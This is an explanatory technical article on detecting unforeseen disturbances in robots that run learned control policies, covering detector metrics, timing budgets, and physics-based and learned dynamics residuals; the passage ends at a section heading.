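# Detecting unforeseen disturbances in robots at runtime and limiting a learned control policy in response

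## Why a learned policy does not notice that conditions have changed

Many robots now walk, balance and handle objects under a learned control policy, a function that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. The function is nearly always a neural network, and a training program adjusts it, often in simulation, until the robot performs well across the training conditions. In other conditions, which engineers call out-of-distribution (OOD), the policy keeps issuing commands and gives no warning. Runtime disturbance detection adds a second program, the detector or monitor, which checks the running robot for signs of an unfamiliar load, floor or fault so that the system can limit the policy or correct for the change.

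On 19 July 2025 Cix Liv, of the robot-fighting company REK, posted a widely seen video of a humanoid robot that hung from a crane and thrashed its arms and legs until the crane came down. Liv blamed human error: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground", as Futurism reported in *I'm so sorry*. Futurism thought the robot was a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, but Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, called it a Unitree H1. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) also lists an H1, but its summary is AI-generated, so it adds little weight. Nobody had independently verified the video when Ngo wrote, and it may have been a publicity stunt.

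A similar video from a Chinese factory had circulated in early May 2025 and is easy to confuse with the crane incident. Fox News' *Warfare fought by robots* places the crane incident in a Chinese factory, although REK is a US company according to Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025). The robot in the May video was an H1 on a test frame, and the cause of its behavior is unknown. heise online's *Malfunction* presumed a code error, and Ngo (2025) repeated this as a preliminary suggestion in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?* New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* guessed instead that the tether had upset the robot's sense of balance. Unitree had not confirmed either explanation.

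Liv's explanation for what happened in July is plausible. Fourier, another humanoid maker, instructs its users to hand control to the learned walking policy only after the robot is standing firmly on the ground. A walking policy learns that pushing a foot down moves the body. In the air, the same push moves only the leg, so the body stays in place and the policy commands another correction. Liv's one-line account is not enough to tell whether this happened, but the rest of the control system makes it easy for this kind of failure to occur.

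### The control loop

A policy runs in a loop. The sensors produce an observation, the policy computes an action from it, the motors carry out the action, and the sensors measure the robot's new state. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for TOCABI, a humanoid that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. Its observation consists of 47 numbers: the body's rotation rate (3), the direction of gravity (3), the velocity command (3), the angles and speeds of twelve leg joints (24), a timing signal for the gait (2) and the previous action (12). The policy returns twelve numbers, one for each leg joint, 125 times a second, or once every 8 milliseconds.

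The policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t)$ from the observation $o_t$, and the physics $P$ produces the next state, $s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. A dropped payload or a patch of ice immediately changes $P$ but not $\pi$, which was fixed in training.

TOCABI's 47 numbers do not include whether a foot is touching the ground. The simulator has that information, but Cha and colleagues class it among the quantities that a real robot cannot measure or can only estimate poorly, and they withhold it from the policy's direct input. Instead, a second network is trained to compress recent observations into 24 numbers that carry the missing information. This works when the recent observations resemble something in the training data, which they may not for a robot on a crane.

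The network multiplies and adds its inputs and applies nonlinear functions to them, so it produces twelve numbers from any 47 values. None of those numbers indicates that the inputs are unfamiliar. The controller then clips each number to the range from −1 to 1 and converts it to a joint target or a torque, so even a nonsensical result reaches the motors as a valid command. A "confident" command here is only one sent at full strength with no indication of uncertainty.

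Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, almost always assigns high confidence to inputs far from its training data. The experiments in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), however, found that outputs often drift towards one constant value, close to the best guess the network could make without seeing any input. This drift is milder than erratic behaviour and can serve as a warning in a classifier, but it is little help to a biped, which stays upright only by continually correcting itself.

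Value networks, which estimate how well an action will turn out, have the same weakness. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a language model that planned a robot's tasks sometimes proposed impossible skills, such as picking up the table. The value networks had not been trained on such inputs, yet they scored some of them highly, and the planner chose the invalid skill. To detect unfamiliar inputs, the system measured how much several value networks disagreed. Their disagreement was about ten times larger on the impossible inputs than on familiar ones.

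### How errors compound

As Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench*, each action a robot takes changes the state that follows, so its policy helps generate its own future inputs. A wrong action under changed conditions leads to a less familiar observation, and the next action is likely to be worse. An image classifier's errors do not build up this way, because mislabeling one photograph does not affect the next photograph.

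A toy calculation gives the scale. Suppose that a disturbance adds a small error $d$ at every step, and that the loop multiplies the existing error by a factor $k$:

$$e_{t+1} = k\,e_t + d$$

With $k = 0.98$ the loop damps errors, and the total error levels off at $d/(1-0.98) = 50d$, so the robot leans but does not fall. With $k = 1.02$ the loop amplifies errors. After one second at 125 steps per second, the total is about $544d$ and still growing, so the robot falls.

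*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves a stronger result for policies that learn only from recorded demonstrations. Even when a system settles on its own after a disturbance and the expert keeps it stable, a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors in operation that exceed its errors on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens because the demonstrations do not fully determine the dynamics, so a policy that copies the expert closely may still destabilise the system it controls. In a simulation of one such system, applying no control ended up better than every learned policy tested. For systems that are unstable without control, exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, whatever the learning method.

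The theorem does not apply directly to most walking robots, because their policies are trained in simulation, where they experience the results of their own mistakes. Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to reduce the problem, such as using demonstrations that cover a wider range of states and policies that commit to several actions at a time. But training in a simulator teaches recovery under the simulator's physics, and a disturbance departs from those physics. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reflects the same concern. It looks for several unfamiliar observations in a row because they are likely to build up errors from which the policy cannot recover.

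### Where disturbances enter

A disturbance can enter the control loop at five places. The training settings in *CrossBFM* (2026), which trains one behaviour model for several humanoid bodies, include an example of each.

| Point of entry | Example | Range in *CrossBFM* training |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A joint encoder reads slightly off | ±0.01 rad |
| Actuation | A motor responds too weakly or too strongly | 0.8 to 1.2 times normal |
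| The robot's own dynamics | The pelvis is heavier or lighter | ±3 kg |
| Outside forces | A push changes the body's velocity | up to 0.5 m/s along each horizontal axis, every 1 to 3 s |
| Surroundings | The floor is more or less slippery | friction of 0.3 to 1.2 |

Where a disturbance enters the system affects what a monitor can detect. A broken sensor can produce readings that look wrong individually. A delayed sensor produces normal readings that arrive late, so a monitor that checks each reading separately will miss the delay. When a motor is stuck, the sensor readings remain accurate, but the robot's motion no longer matches the commands.

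It also affects how researchers can test a monitor. Mittag and colleagues imitated sensor faults by editing recordings of normal runs, but they injected motor and dynamics faults while the policy was running, because those faults change the rest of the run. On a real robot, the policy would also act on the faulty sensor readings, and the edited recordings leave out the effects of those actions.

### What training under randomised conditions covers

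The standard defence is to vary the simulated conditions during training, which is called domain randomisation. For their baseline policy, Cha and colleagues varied floor friction and the mass of each body part between 0.6 and 1.4 times the default, motor strength by up to 20 percent either way, and the delay between command and movement up to 10 milliseconds. They also added sensor noise and random pushes. Training took about 983 million simulated steps, or roughly 91 days of robot time at 125 steps per second.

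They then worked out what this variation amounts to. Split each quantity in the robot's equation of motion into a nominal value and a deviation, and move all the deviations to one side:

$$T_{\text{inertia}} + T_{\text{velocity}} + T_{\text{gravity}} + T_{\text{ground}} = u + \delta(s, p)$$

The left side describes the nominal robot: inertia, velocity effects, gravity and contact with the ground. On the right, $u$ is the torque that the policy commands, and $\delta$ combines every deviation into one extra torque, which depends on the robot's state $s$ and the simulator's settings $p$. A heavier torso, a weak motor and a slippery floor all become extra torques at the joints. Randomised training prepares a policy only for the extra torques that some permitted setting of $p$ can produce. If the simulator has no setting for the softness of the ground, or its motor model omits a kind of friction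 that the real gearbox has, randomising the existing settings over wider ranges will not prepare the policy for those effects.

In simulated tests by Cha and colleagues, the baseline policy completed 1,928 of 2,048 runs (94.1 percent) within its training ranges. When they widened the ranges by 10 percent and varied the ground friction, it completed 1,832 (89.5 percent). Failures rose by 80 percent, from 120 to 216.

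Disturbances of a new kind did far more damage. With springy joints, which training had never included, two of the three trained copies of the baseline collapsed and the third stopped making progress. On soft, uneven ground with altered feet, all three fell within six seconds. On the real robot, every copy fell on a gym mat 6 cm thick. Three copies is a small sample, however, and the baseline was weak even without the springs. It averaged only 0.42 m/s against a command of 0.8 m/s, so a better-tuned policy might have lasted longer.

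Cha and colleagues' method replaces most of the randomized simulation parameters with small random neural networks that add a new pattern of torques in each training run. Its success rate fell only from 99.7 to 98.4 percent under the wider ranges, and all its copies crossed the mat. With the springy joints, however, it reached only 0.36 m/s. Better training widens the range of conditions a policy can handle, but that range is still limited.

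A learned policy can still succeed outside the conditions it was trained on. The four-legged robot in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) met gaps of at most 0.55 m in training and later galloped across gaps of 0.8 m. A monitor that stopped the robot at every unfamiliar gap would have prevented those crossings, so novelty alone is a poor reason to intervene.

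### Detecting, choosing and acting

A system that deals with disturbances at runtime must detect that conditions have changed, choose a response, and carry it out by restricting the policy or adapting to the change. One way to detect a change is to compare the motion that a model predicted with the motion that the sensors measured. The difference is called the dynamics residual.

In *Adapting by Analogy* (2025), a robot that acts on camera images uses a fast detector to score how closely each observation resembles the training data. If the score is above a threshold, the robot executes the policy's action as usual. Otherwise, the system asks a human expert which familiar situation the current one corresponds to, and alters the policy's input to match. *PROOF* (2026) describes a legged robot that crosses obstacles using a depth camera and does not need an expert. When the camera's view is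 out-of-distribution, a gating mechanism switches the robot to a safe fallback form of perception, and it can keep moving.

Even with good detection, the right response depends on the robot's situation. Cutting the motors would probably have saved REK's crane, because the robot was already hanging from it, but doing so to a robot halfway down a staircase would make it fall.

### Measuring a detector

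Most detectors produce an anomaly score at each step and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an engineer records the highest score in each of nine runs. The four runs with a disturbance score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The five nominal (normal) runs score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

- The **true-positive rate** is the share of disturbed runs that raise an alarm: 3 of 4, or 75 percent.
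- The **false-positive rate** is the share of nominal runs that raise one: 1 of 5, or 20 percent.
- **AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen disturbed run scores higher than a randomly chosen nominal one. There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, and the disturbed run scores higher in 17, so the AUROC is 0.85. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The threshold plays no part.
- **Detection delay** is the time from the start of the disturbance to the first alarm. If a payload shifts at step 250 and the alarm comes at step 300, the delay is 50 steps, or 0.4 seconds at 125 steps per second.

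Each figure depends on whether the engineer counted runs or steps, and these rates are per run. At 125 steps per second, a false-positive rate of 1 percent per step means more than one false alarm every second, which is much worse than a rate of 20 percent per run.

The mean detection delay depends on how the engineer counts missed disturbances. If the delays in the three detected runs above were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, their mean would be 0.4 seconds. Mittag and colleagues count a miss as an alarm at the end of the run. If the fourth run continued for 8 seconds after the disturbance began, that rule would raise the mean to 2.3 seconds.

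AUROC can also mislead when a detector's score drifts during a normal run. One of Mittag and colleagues' detectors had a high AUROC until they compared disturbed and clean scores from the same time steps. The AUROC then fell to 0.54, barely above chance, because the score had mostly been separating early steps from late ones.

A high true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a detector that always raises an alarm catches every run it should flag. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), when the robot started from an altered position, a detector called logpZO caught 99 percent of the runs it should have flagged but also raised an alarm in 51 percent of the runs it should have left alone. The two detectors that gave the earliest alarms also gave the most false ones, both with altered starting positions and with altered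 camera views.

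## Deciding what the monitor must catch and how quickly

Before choosing a detector for a robot in service, engineers have to decide which changes in conditions matter and how soon after a change starts the alarm must come. Until they decide which runs should trigger an alarm, they can't call any alarm true or false.

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, asked how much a detector of unfamiliar conditions adds to the safety of a learned policy. They proposed five design steps:

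1. Describe the conditions in which the robot will operate (its operational design domain).
2. Work out how unknown events could show themselves there.
3. Design a detector for those signs.
4. Set the alarm threshold.
5. Choose a fallback policy that takes over after an alarm.

For the second step, an engineer can go through the five places where a disturbance can enter the control loop, since unforeseen events can't be listed individually. A dog leaning on a robot's leg, a gust of wind and a snagged cable all enter as outside forces.

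In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew up a list of this kind for walking humanoids, based on hardware experiments. Its six entries are sensor noise, outside forces, a slipping foot, a tripping foot, delays in the control loop, and a mismatch between the robot's real and modelled dynamics. They applied one to three of these in each simulation run because real falls usually have several causes at once.

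For robot arms, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) gives a longer list, with 22 changes that are in place before the task begins and 20 that appear partway through, such as a moved object, a blocked camera or a brief delay. A check before the task can find a shifted camera without time pressure, but the monitor has limited time to detect a camera that fails mid-task.

### What counts as unknown

A situation can be unknown to a policy because the environment changed after training, because the policy never explored that part of the environment, or because it learned too little from what it encountered. More testing in the training environment can expose the last two causes. Haider and colleagues focused on the first and set out eight competing definitions of an unknown situation.

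| Basis of comparison | What counts as unknown | Limitation or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Anything the policy did not meet in training | Allows strict guarantees but no generalisation |
| Single states | A state far from every training state | Ignores motion and order |
| Trajectories | A run whose states lie far from those of training runs | A familiar movement a little to one side can look stranger than a new movement nearby |
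| Process | A next state that a model of the training environment did not predict | Needs a good model |
| Context | A property such as friction outside its training values | Does not capture what objects mean |
| Meaning | A new kind of object or scene | No general way to measure it |
| Reward | A situation with different expected future reward | A deployed robot rarely receives the reward signal |
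| Task | A different job, such as throwing boxes instead of lifting them | States can be new in unchanged surroundings |

Each definition leads to a different detector, and each detector misses some of the unknowns that the other definitions cover. Haider and colleagues tested three of them on a simulated seven-joint arm that picks up a box and carries it to a target. The policy receives 25 numbers describing the gripper, the box and the target, and succeeds about 99 percent of the time.

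The *state* detector measured how far the current state lay from recorded nominal states. The *sequence* detector predicted the next several states with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, and used the prediction error as its score. The *dynamics* detector, called PEDM, predicted the next state from the current state and action, so its score was a dynamics residual. All three used 100 nominal runs as training data.

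The researchers then ran the unchanged policy 100 times under each of five disturbances. They called a run critical if the box fell to the floor or fell more than 10 cm onto the table. Each group of three figures in the table below gives the results for the state, sequence and dynamics detectors, in that order.

| Disturbance | Failed tasks | Critical runs | Preventable | AUROC | Critical runs caught in time (%) | Alarms in other disturbed runs (%) |
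|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 86 | 52 | 51 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 83 / 94 / 98 | 100 / 98 / 98 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 18 | 30 | 30 | 0.76 / 0.77 / 0.78 | 10 / 13 / 43 | 40 / 54 / 56 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 44 | 36 | 32 | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 58 / 69 / 81 | 97 / 97 / 98 |
| Box near the table's edge | 11 | 12 | 11 | 0.83 / 0.73 / 0.77 | 92 / 67 / 75 | 86 / 70 / 52 |
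| Box moving at 0.25 m/s | 56 | 68 | 27 | 0.95 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 18 / 32 / 29 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

In the AUROC column, every step of a disturbed run counts as something to detect. The detectors score about the same on this measure, averaging 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90.

The next two columns show whether the alarm came early enough to prevent the drop. Haider and colleagues replayed each critical run and halted the arm at earlier and earlier steps until the box no longer fell. The last step at which halting worked was on average 10 to 20 steps before the drop, and they counted any later alarm as a miss. With this deadline, the detectors' averages differ. The state detector caught 52 percent of critical runs in time, the sequence detector 55 percent and the dynamics detector 65 percent.

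The dynamics detector does better with the heavy box because the box looks normal until the gripper tries to lift it, and only that detector compares the motion with the command. The ranking reverses when the box is near the table's edge, because its position is unusual from the start but the physics is ordinary. The samples are small, though. At the table's edge, the difference between 92 and 75 percent is 11 drops against 9.

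The detectors scored poorly on the moving box largely because of the fallback, which only held the arm still. Holding still could not have prevented 41 of the 68 drops, so no detector could have scored above 40 percent.

The most discouraging result, in the last column, is that on average the detectors raised an alarm in 81 to 85 percent of the disturbed runs in which nothing critical happened. This is partly because the threshold allowed one nominal step in a hundred to raise an alarm, and a run has many steps. But Haider and colleagues concluded that such detectors are sensitive without being specific, and did not resolve how to tell a dangerous novelty from a harmless one.

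### Predicting failure instead of novelty

Several groups have since changed what the detector has to predict. *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) labels a run by whether the robot completed its task, regardless of how familiar the scene was. Its results show that an unfamiliar scene does not always lead to failure. On simulated household tasks, π0, a vision-language-action model (a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements), succeeded in 94.2 percent of the original tasks, 79.6 percent under new lighting and 15.8 percent when the camera viewpoint changed.

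An alarm at every change of lighting would therefore have been unnecessary about four times in five. About 6 percent of the original tasks failed even though there was nothing new to detect. Retraining the same model with Zhang and colleagues' method raised success under new viewpoints to 61.7 percent. Because the danger of a change depends on the policy, the list of disturbances needs to be reviewed after each retraining.

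Zhang and colleagues' failure detector reached an AUROC of 0.924. It caught 77.9 percent of failed runs and raised an alarm in 8.5 percent of successful ones. These results are not comparable with the much weaker 2024 results because the tests differed. Zhang and colleagues pooled eight conditions with very different success rates, so a detector could get part of its score by recognising the hard conditions. They also counted an alarm as correct even if it came too late to help.

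Task success is also an imperfect label for safety. With the heavy box, Haider and colleagues recorded 30 critical runs but only 18 failed tasks, so in at least 12 runs the arm dropped the box and still delivered it. A detector trained on task outcomes would learn not to flag those runs.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) credit an alarm only if it comes by the time the mistake becomes apparent. The maximum score is 100, and a detector that raised alarms at random would get about 20. On tasks from the training set, their detector scored between 48 and 75 in six settings. On new tasks, where a monitor is most needed, it scored between 26 and 48, with the lowest score on a real robot.

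*CheckVLA* (2026) provides the most useful label for setting a deadline. Two annotators, who did not know the detector's scores, marked the first observable deviation in each failed run and the last time recovery was possible. The system has to detect the deviation and respond between those two times.

Novelty detectors still have the practical advantage of needing no recordings of failures. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses a novelty score but judges it by whether runs succeed. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses one classifier for the type of change in the input and a separate predictor of failure. It would be sensible to let novelty alone slow the robot or start a recording, but to reserve a takeover for predicted failure, because policies can often handle brief, mild departures from their training conditions, as *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*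 notes.

*Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) defines a critical fault as one that leads to a fall. In simulation, the standing controller for Digit, a two-legged robot 1.6 m tall, withstands a sudden jolt of up to 207.4 newtons but a gradual push of only 28.8 newtons. A monitor that reacted to sudden or large forces would raise alarms for jolts that Digit survives and miss a weaker, gradual push that makes it fall.

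### How much time there is

A falling robot gives the clearest deadline. Treat it as an inverted pendulum, a mass balanced on a rigid leg, with its centre of mass at height $h = 0.8$ m and nothing correcting the fall. For small tilts $\theta$, gravity accelerates the fall in proportion to the tilt:

$$\ddot{\theta} = \frac{g}{h}\,\theta, \qquad \theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(\frac{t}{T}\right), \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{h}{g}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8}{9.81}} \approx 0.29 \text{ s}$$

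Suppose the robot starts at rest with a tilt of 2 degrees and is past saving at 20 degrees. The time between them is

$$t = T\,\operatorname{arccosh}\!\left(\frac{20}{2}\right) \approx 0.2856 \times 2.993 \approx 0.85 \text{ s},$$

or about 43 control steps at 50 Hz. One way to divide that time is as follows.

| Stage | Time | Steps | Tilt at the end, if nothing corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.40 s | 20 | 4.3° |
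| Switching to the other controller | 0.06 s | 3 | 5.2° |
| Recovery | 0.39 s | about 20 | 20° |

The division is an assumption, and a team would replace it with measured times for its own robot, but it cannot choose how the tilt grows. The tilt increases by less than 3 degrees in the first half of the fall and by more than 15 in the second. Detection therefore has to work while the signal is still small, because each tenth of a second lost early on leads to a much larger tilt later.

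The 20-degree limit is also generous. If the robot keeps its feet planted, its ankles can stop the fall only while $x + \dot{x}T$ stays within the length of the foot, where $x$ is the horizontal distance of the centre of mass from the ankle and $\dot{x}$ is its speed. With 10 cm of foot in front of the ankle, this condition fails after 0.36 seconds, and from then on the robot has to take a step.

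A push leaves less time to respond. If a shove sets the same robot's centre of mass moving at 0.5 m/s, the robot reaches 20 degrees in about 0.36 seconds. Switching and recovery alone take 0.45 seconds in the table above, so even an instant alarm would come too late. The policy itself has to withstand pushes of that size, and the monitor can only prepare the robot for landing.

Published warning times also differ between detectors meant for recovery and those meant for landing. In simulation, Prabhakaran and colleagues' detector raised its alarm on average 1.17 seconds before the fall, and switching to another controller prevented 97 percent of falls. Digit had more time than the pendulum because its controller was still resisting the fall. Meng and colleagues' detector is designed to trigger only once the fall is unavoidable. It gives 0.41 seconds of warning before impact, which is enough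 for a humanoid to turn and shield its head and hands.

A low, stable robot on wheels can stop safely, so the time allowed for detection depends on how far away the nearest obstacle is. At 1.5 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 1 m/s every second, the robot needs $1.5^2/(2 \times 1) \approx 1.1$ m to stop. If the nearest obstacle is 2 m away, detection and switching can take nearly 0.6 seconds. Each further tenth of a second adds 15 cm to the distance travelled, so the effect of delay grows linearly rather than exponentially. If a wet floor halves the braking, the robot needs 2.25 m and will hit the obstacle however fast the detector is, so the specification needs a lower speed limit for that case.

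Not every failure has to be caught quickly. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* separates erratic movement, which a monitor must catch as quickly as possible, from smooth movement that makes no progress. Lack of progress only becomes visible over a longer period, so an early alarm for it would usually be false.

### Writing the specification

The monitor's deadline depends on the safe state the robot must reach, and a humanoid's safe state changes with what it is doing. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, define a safe stop as upright, nearly stationary, with stable foot contact and with height and posture within limits. They trained a stopping policy for the Unitree G1 that stopped safely from 96.4 percent of 179,650 simulated starting states based on recorded human movement. The success rate stayed above 94 percent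 at speeds below 2 m/s, and the robot's limit for recovery was about 2 to 3 m/s.

On the real robot, the policy failed in at most 3 of 30 attempts at each of the three easiest movements, and in 28 of 30 attempts at the most difficult one. Standing still is not a safe option for a robot attempting the most difficult movement, and a controlled fall may do less harm than a forced stop.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. Six needless ten-second pauses an hour waste one minute, but one needless fall can break the robot. The limit should be set as a number of false alarms per hour. Meng and colleagues' detector misjudges only 0.06 percent of stable states, but at 50 checks a second that would be 108 wrong readings an hour if ordinary operation were as rough as their tests. Earlier warnings also bring more false alarms. When they changed the training labels to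 lengthen the warning from 0.29 to 0.70 seconds, the share of stable states it misjudged rose from 0.04 to 0.16 percent.

The form below is filled in for an imaginary humanoid that carries boxes. The 0.40 seconds comes from the pendulum budget, and the other numbers are placeholders.

| Phase of the task | Disturbances to catch | Longest permitted delay | Tolerable false alarms | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
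| Hanging from a crane | Feet off the ground | Before the walking policy starts | 10 per hour | Motors off |
| Standing with a box | Shifting load, weak ankle motor | 0.40 s | 1 per hour | Standing still, feet planted |
| Walking below 2 m/s | Slippery floor, delayed sensor, weak motor | 0.30 s | 0.1 per hour | Standing, after braking steps |
| Moving above 2 m/s | The same | 0.20 s | 0.01 per hour | Slower walk, then standing; controlled fall if stopping is no longer possible |
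| On stairs | Missed step, failed camera | 0.20 s | 0.01 per hour | Both feet on a tread, motors on |
| Putting the box down | Jammed box, no progress | 5 s | 2 per hour | Arms still, box supported |

The form also needs a list of changes that must not raise an alarm, such as new lighting or a gentle nudge, with test runs for each. *CheckVLA* includes a test that keeps the threshold fixed while varying harmless changes. Both the form and the list should also record which disturbances the policy has to survive without help, because the permitted delay for a hard push is negative, meaning even an immediate alarm would come too late.

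## Measuring the gap between predicted and actual motion

A dynamics residual is the difference between a robot's predicted and measured motion, computed at every control step. It can reveal the force behind a fall early, because that force acts from the start. Monitoring for an alarming posture detects the fall later, when much of the time to respond has passed. Engineers can derive the prediction from the laws of mechanics or train a network to make it. Policies that work from camera images need a substitute for the residual, because an image does not directly give positions and speeds.

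### Predicting motion from physics

Robot arms that work beside people use a physics-based residual to detect collisions. The method is the generalised-momentum observer, and Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, list commercial arms from KUKA, Franka Emika and ABB among the robots that run it. It starts from the arm's equation of motion:

$$M(q)\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\dot q + g(q) + \tau_F = \tau_m + \tau_{\text{ext}}$$

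Here $q$ holds the joint angles, $M$ is the arm's inertia, $C\dot q$ covers the effects of speed, $g$ is the torque due to gravity, $\tau_F$ is friction and $\tau_m$ is the motor torque. The last term, $\tau_{\text{ext}}$, is the torque from anything the model leaves out, such as contact with a person's shoulder.

In principle the monitor could solve this equation for $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ directly. That would require the acceleration $\ddot q$, which the robot has to estimate by differentiating joint positions twice, and this amplifies noise and adds delay. The observer avoids the problem by tracking momentum, $p = M(q)\dot q$, which depends only on positions and speeds. It adds up the momentum that the known torques should have produced and compares the total with the actual momentum:

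$$r(t) = K\left[p(t) - p(0) - \int_0^t \left(\tau_m - \tau_F + C^{\top}\dot q - g + r\right) ds\right]$$

The residual $r$ has one entry for each joint, and $K$ is a gain that the engineer chooses. Differentiating both sides and substituting the equation of motion leaves

$$\dot r = K(\tau_{\text{ext}} - r),$$

so each entry of $r$ follows the unexplained torque at its own joint with a lag of $1/K$. In experiments by De Luca, in *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, $K$ was 50 per second, which gives a lag of 20 milliseconds. After a sudden push, the residual reaches 63 percent of the true torque in 20 milliseconds and 95 percent in 60.

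The observer needs the motor torques, the joint angles and speeds, and an accurate model of the arm's masses and friction, but no touch sensors or list of possible faults. In one of De Luca's simulations, the two motors of an arm each cut out for several seconds. The joint angles showed no clear sign of this, but the residuals reproduced the missing torques, each at the right joint. On a real two-link robot, the observer also detected a motor that lost 10 percent of its power. Because the signal was noisy, De Luca counted a fault only after the residual had stayed above its threshold for 20 milliseconds.

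An unmodelled load appears in the residual even when the arm is still, because gravity keeps pulling on the load. If the arm holds a 2 kg object half a metre horizontally from its shoulder, the object adds $2 \times 9.81 \times 0.5 \approx 9.8$ N·m of torque at the shoulder joint, and the residual settles at that size.

The weak point is the model, because an error in its friction term produces the same residual as a hand pushing on the arm. In cheap gearboxes, backlash (play between the gear teeth) adds further errors. Raising the gain $K$ makes the observer faster but also lets more noise through. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) warns that a poor choice of gain can cause false contact alarms when a robot works with people.

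De Luca also points out that a robot with $n$ joints can distinguish at most $n$ faults that may occur at the same time. A weak elbow motor and a steady push against the elbow can produce the same value in the same entry of $r$.

Detecting disturbances is harder on legged robots because the ground pushes on them constantly as they walk. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) therefore tries to separate the collision force from all other external forces. On a robot with wheeled legs and an arm, *Force-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Sensorless Force Estimation for Wheeled-Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2026) found that the raw residual mixed support forces, gripper forces and model errors. A humanoid's monitor has to subtract the expected foot forces first, and any error in that estimate can hide a gentle push.

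### Learning to predict motion

When engineers can't write down an accurate model, they can train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. They first run the trained policy under nominal conditions and record every transition. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) recorded 50 runs for each of four simulated tasks, which gave between 7,500 and 50,000 transitions per task. They trained the model on 90 percent of this data and used the rest to set the alarm threshold.

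The recordings cover only the motions that this policy makes, so a retrained policy with a new gait needs new recordings. The model also learns any fault present during recording, such as a weak ankle motor, as normal behavior.

It often helps to have the network predict the change in state, $\Delta s_t = s_{t+1} - s_t$, instead of the next state. If a robot speeds up from 1 m/s to 1.04 m/s in one step, a network that predicts the next state could copy its input and be only about 4 percent off without having learned any physics. Copying the input doesn't give a good prediction of the change, so the network has to learn what the action does.

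The simplest anomaly score is the squared error, averaged over the $n$ state variables:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat s_{t+1,i} - s_{t+1,i}\right)^2$$

Radians and metres per second have different scales, so the engineer should first divide each variable by its normal spread. Even then, the squared error treats all moments alike, although a robot's motion is much less predictable when a foot lands than when it swings freely. A probabilistic network handles this by producing a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each variable. The score can then be the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the measured value was improbable:

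$$-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \frac{(s_{t+1}-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \text{const.}$$

A speed error of 0.01 m/s gives a first term of 2 if the network predicted a standard deviation of 0.005 m/s, as in a smooth swing, but only 0.125 if it predicted 0.02 m/s, as at a foot strike. The squared error is 0.0001 in both cases. However, if the network predicts too small a variance, the likelihood-based score becomes huge even for harmless errors.

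Including the action in the model's input matters most when the policy is robust. Such a policy can correct a disturbance so well that the robot never enters an unusual state, and a monitor that uses only states will miss it. But the commands no longer have their usual effect, so a model that takes them as input will predict the wrong motion. Haider and colleagues say this is why their detector worked on a cart that balances a pole, where the policy corrected even strong disturbances.

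The measured gap also depends on what the policy's actions represent. Many policies output target joint angles, and a fast inner controller supplies the torque needed to reach them. If that controller is stiff, an arm with an extra load still reaches nearly the right angle, so a model that predicts joint angles from target angles has almost no prediction error. The extra torque appears in the motor currents, so the monitor should record those too.

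Detecting gradual faults may require longer forecasts. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) predicted observations 1, 10 or 20 steps ahead in seven simulated environments. Averaged over all disturbances, the three horizons performed about equally well, but longer ones did better on a slowly drifting sensor, whose error grows very little in a single step. However, a monitor can check a 20-step forecast only after 20 steps, a delay of 0.4 seconds at 50 steps per second.

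### PEDM and the closest of a thousand guesses

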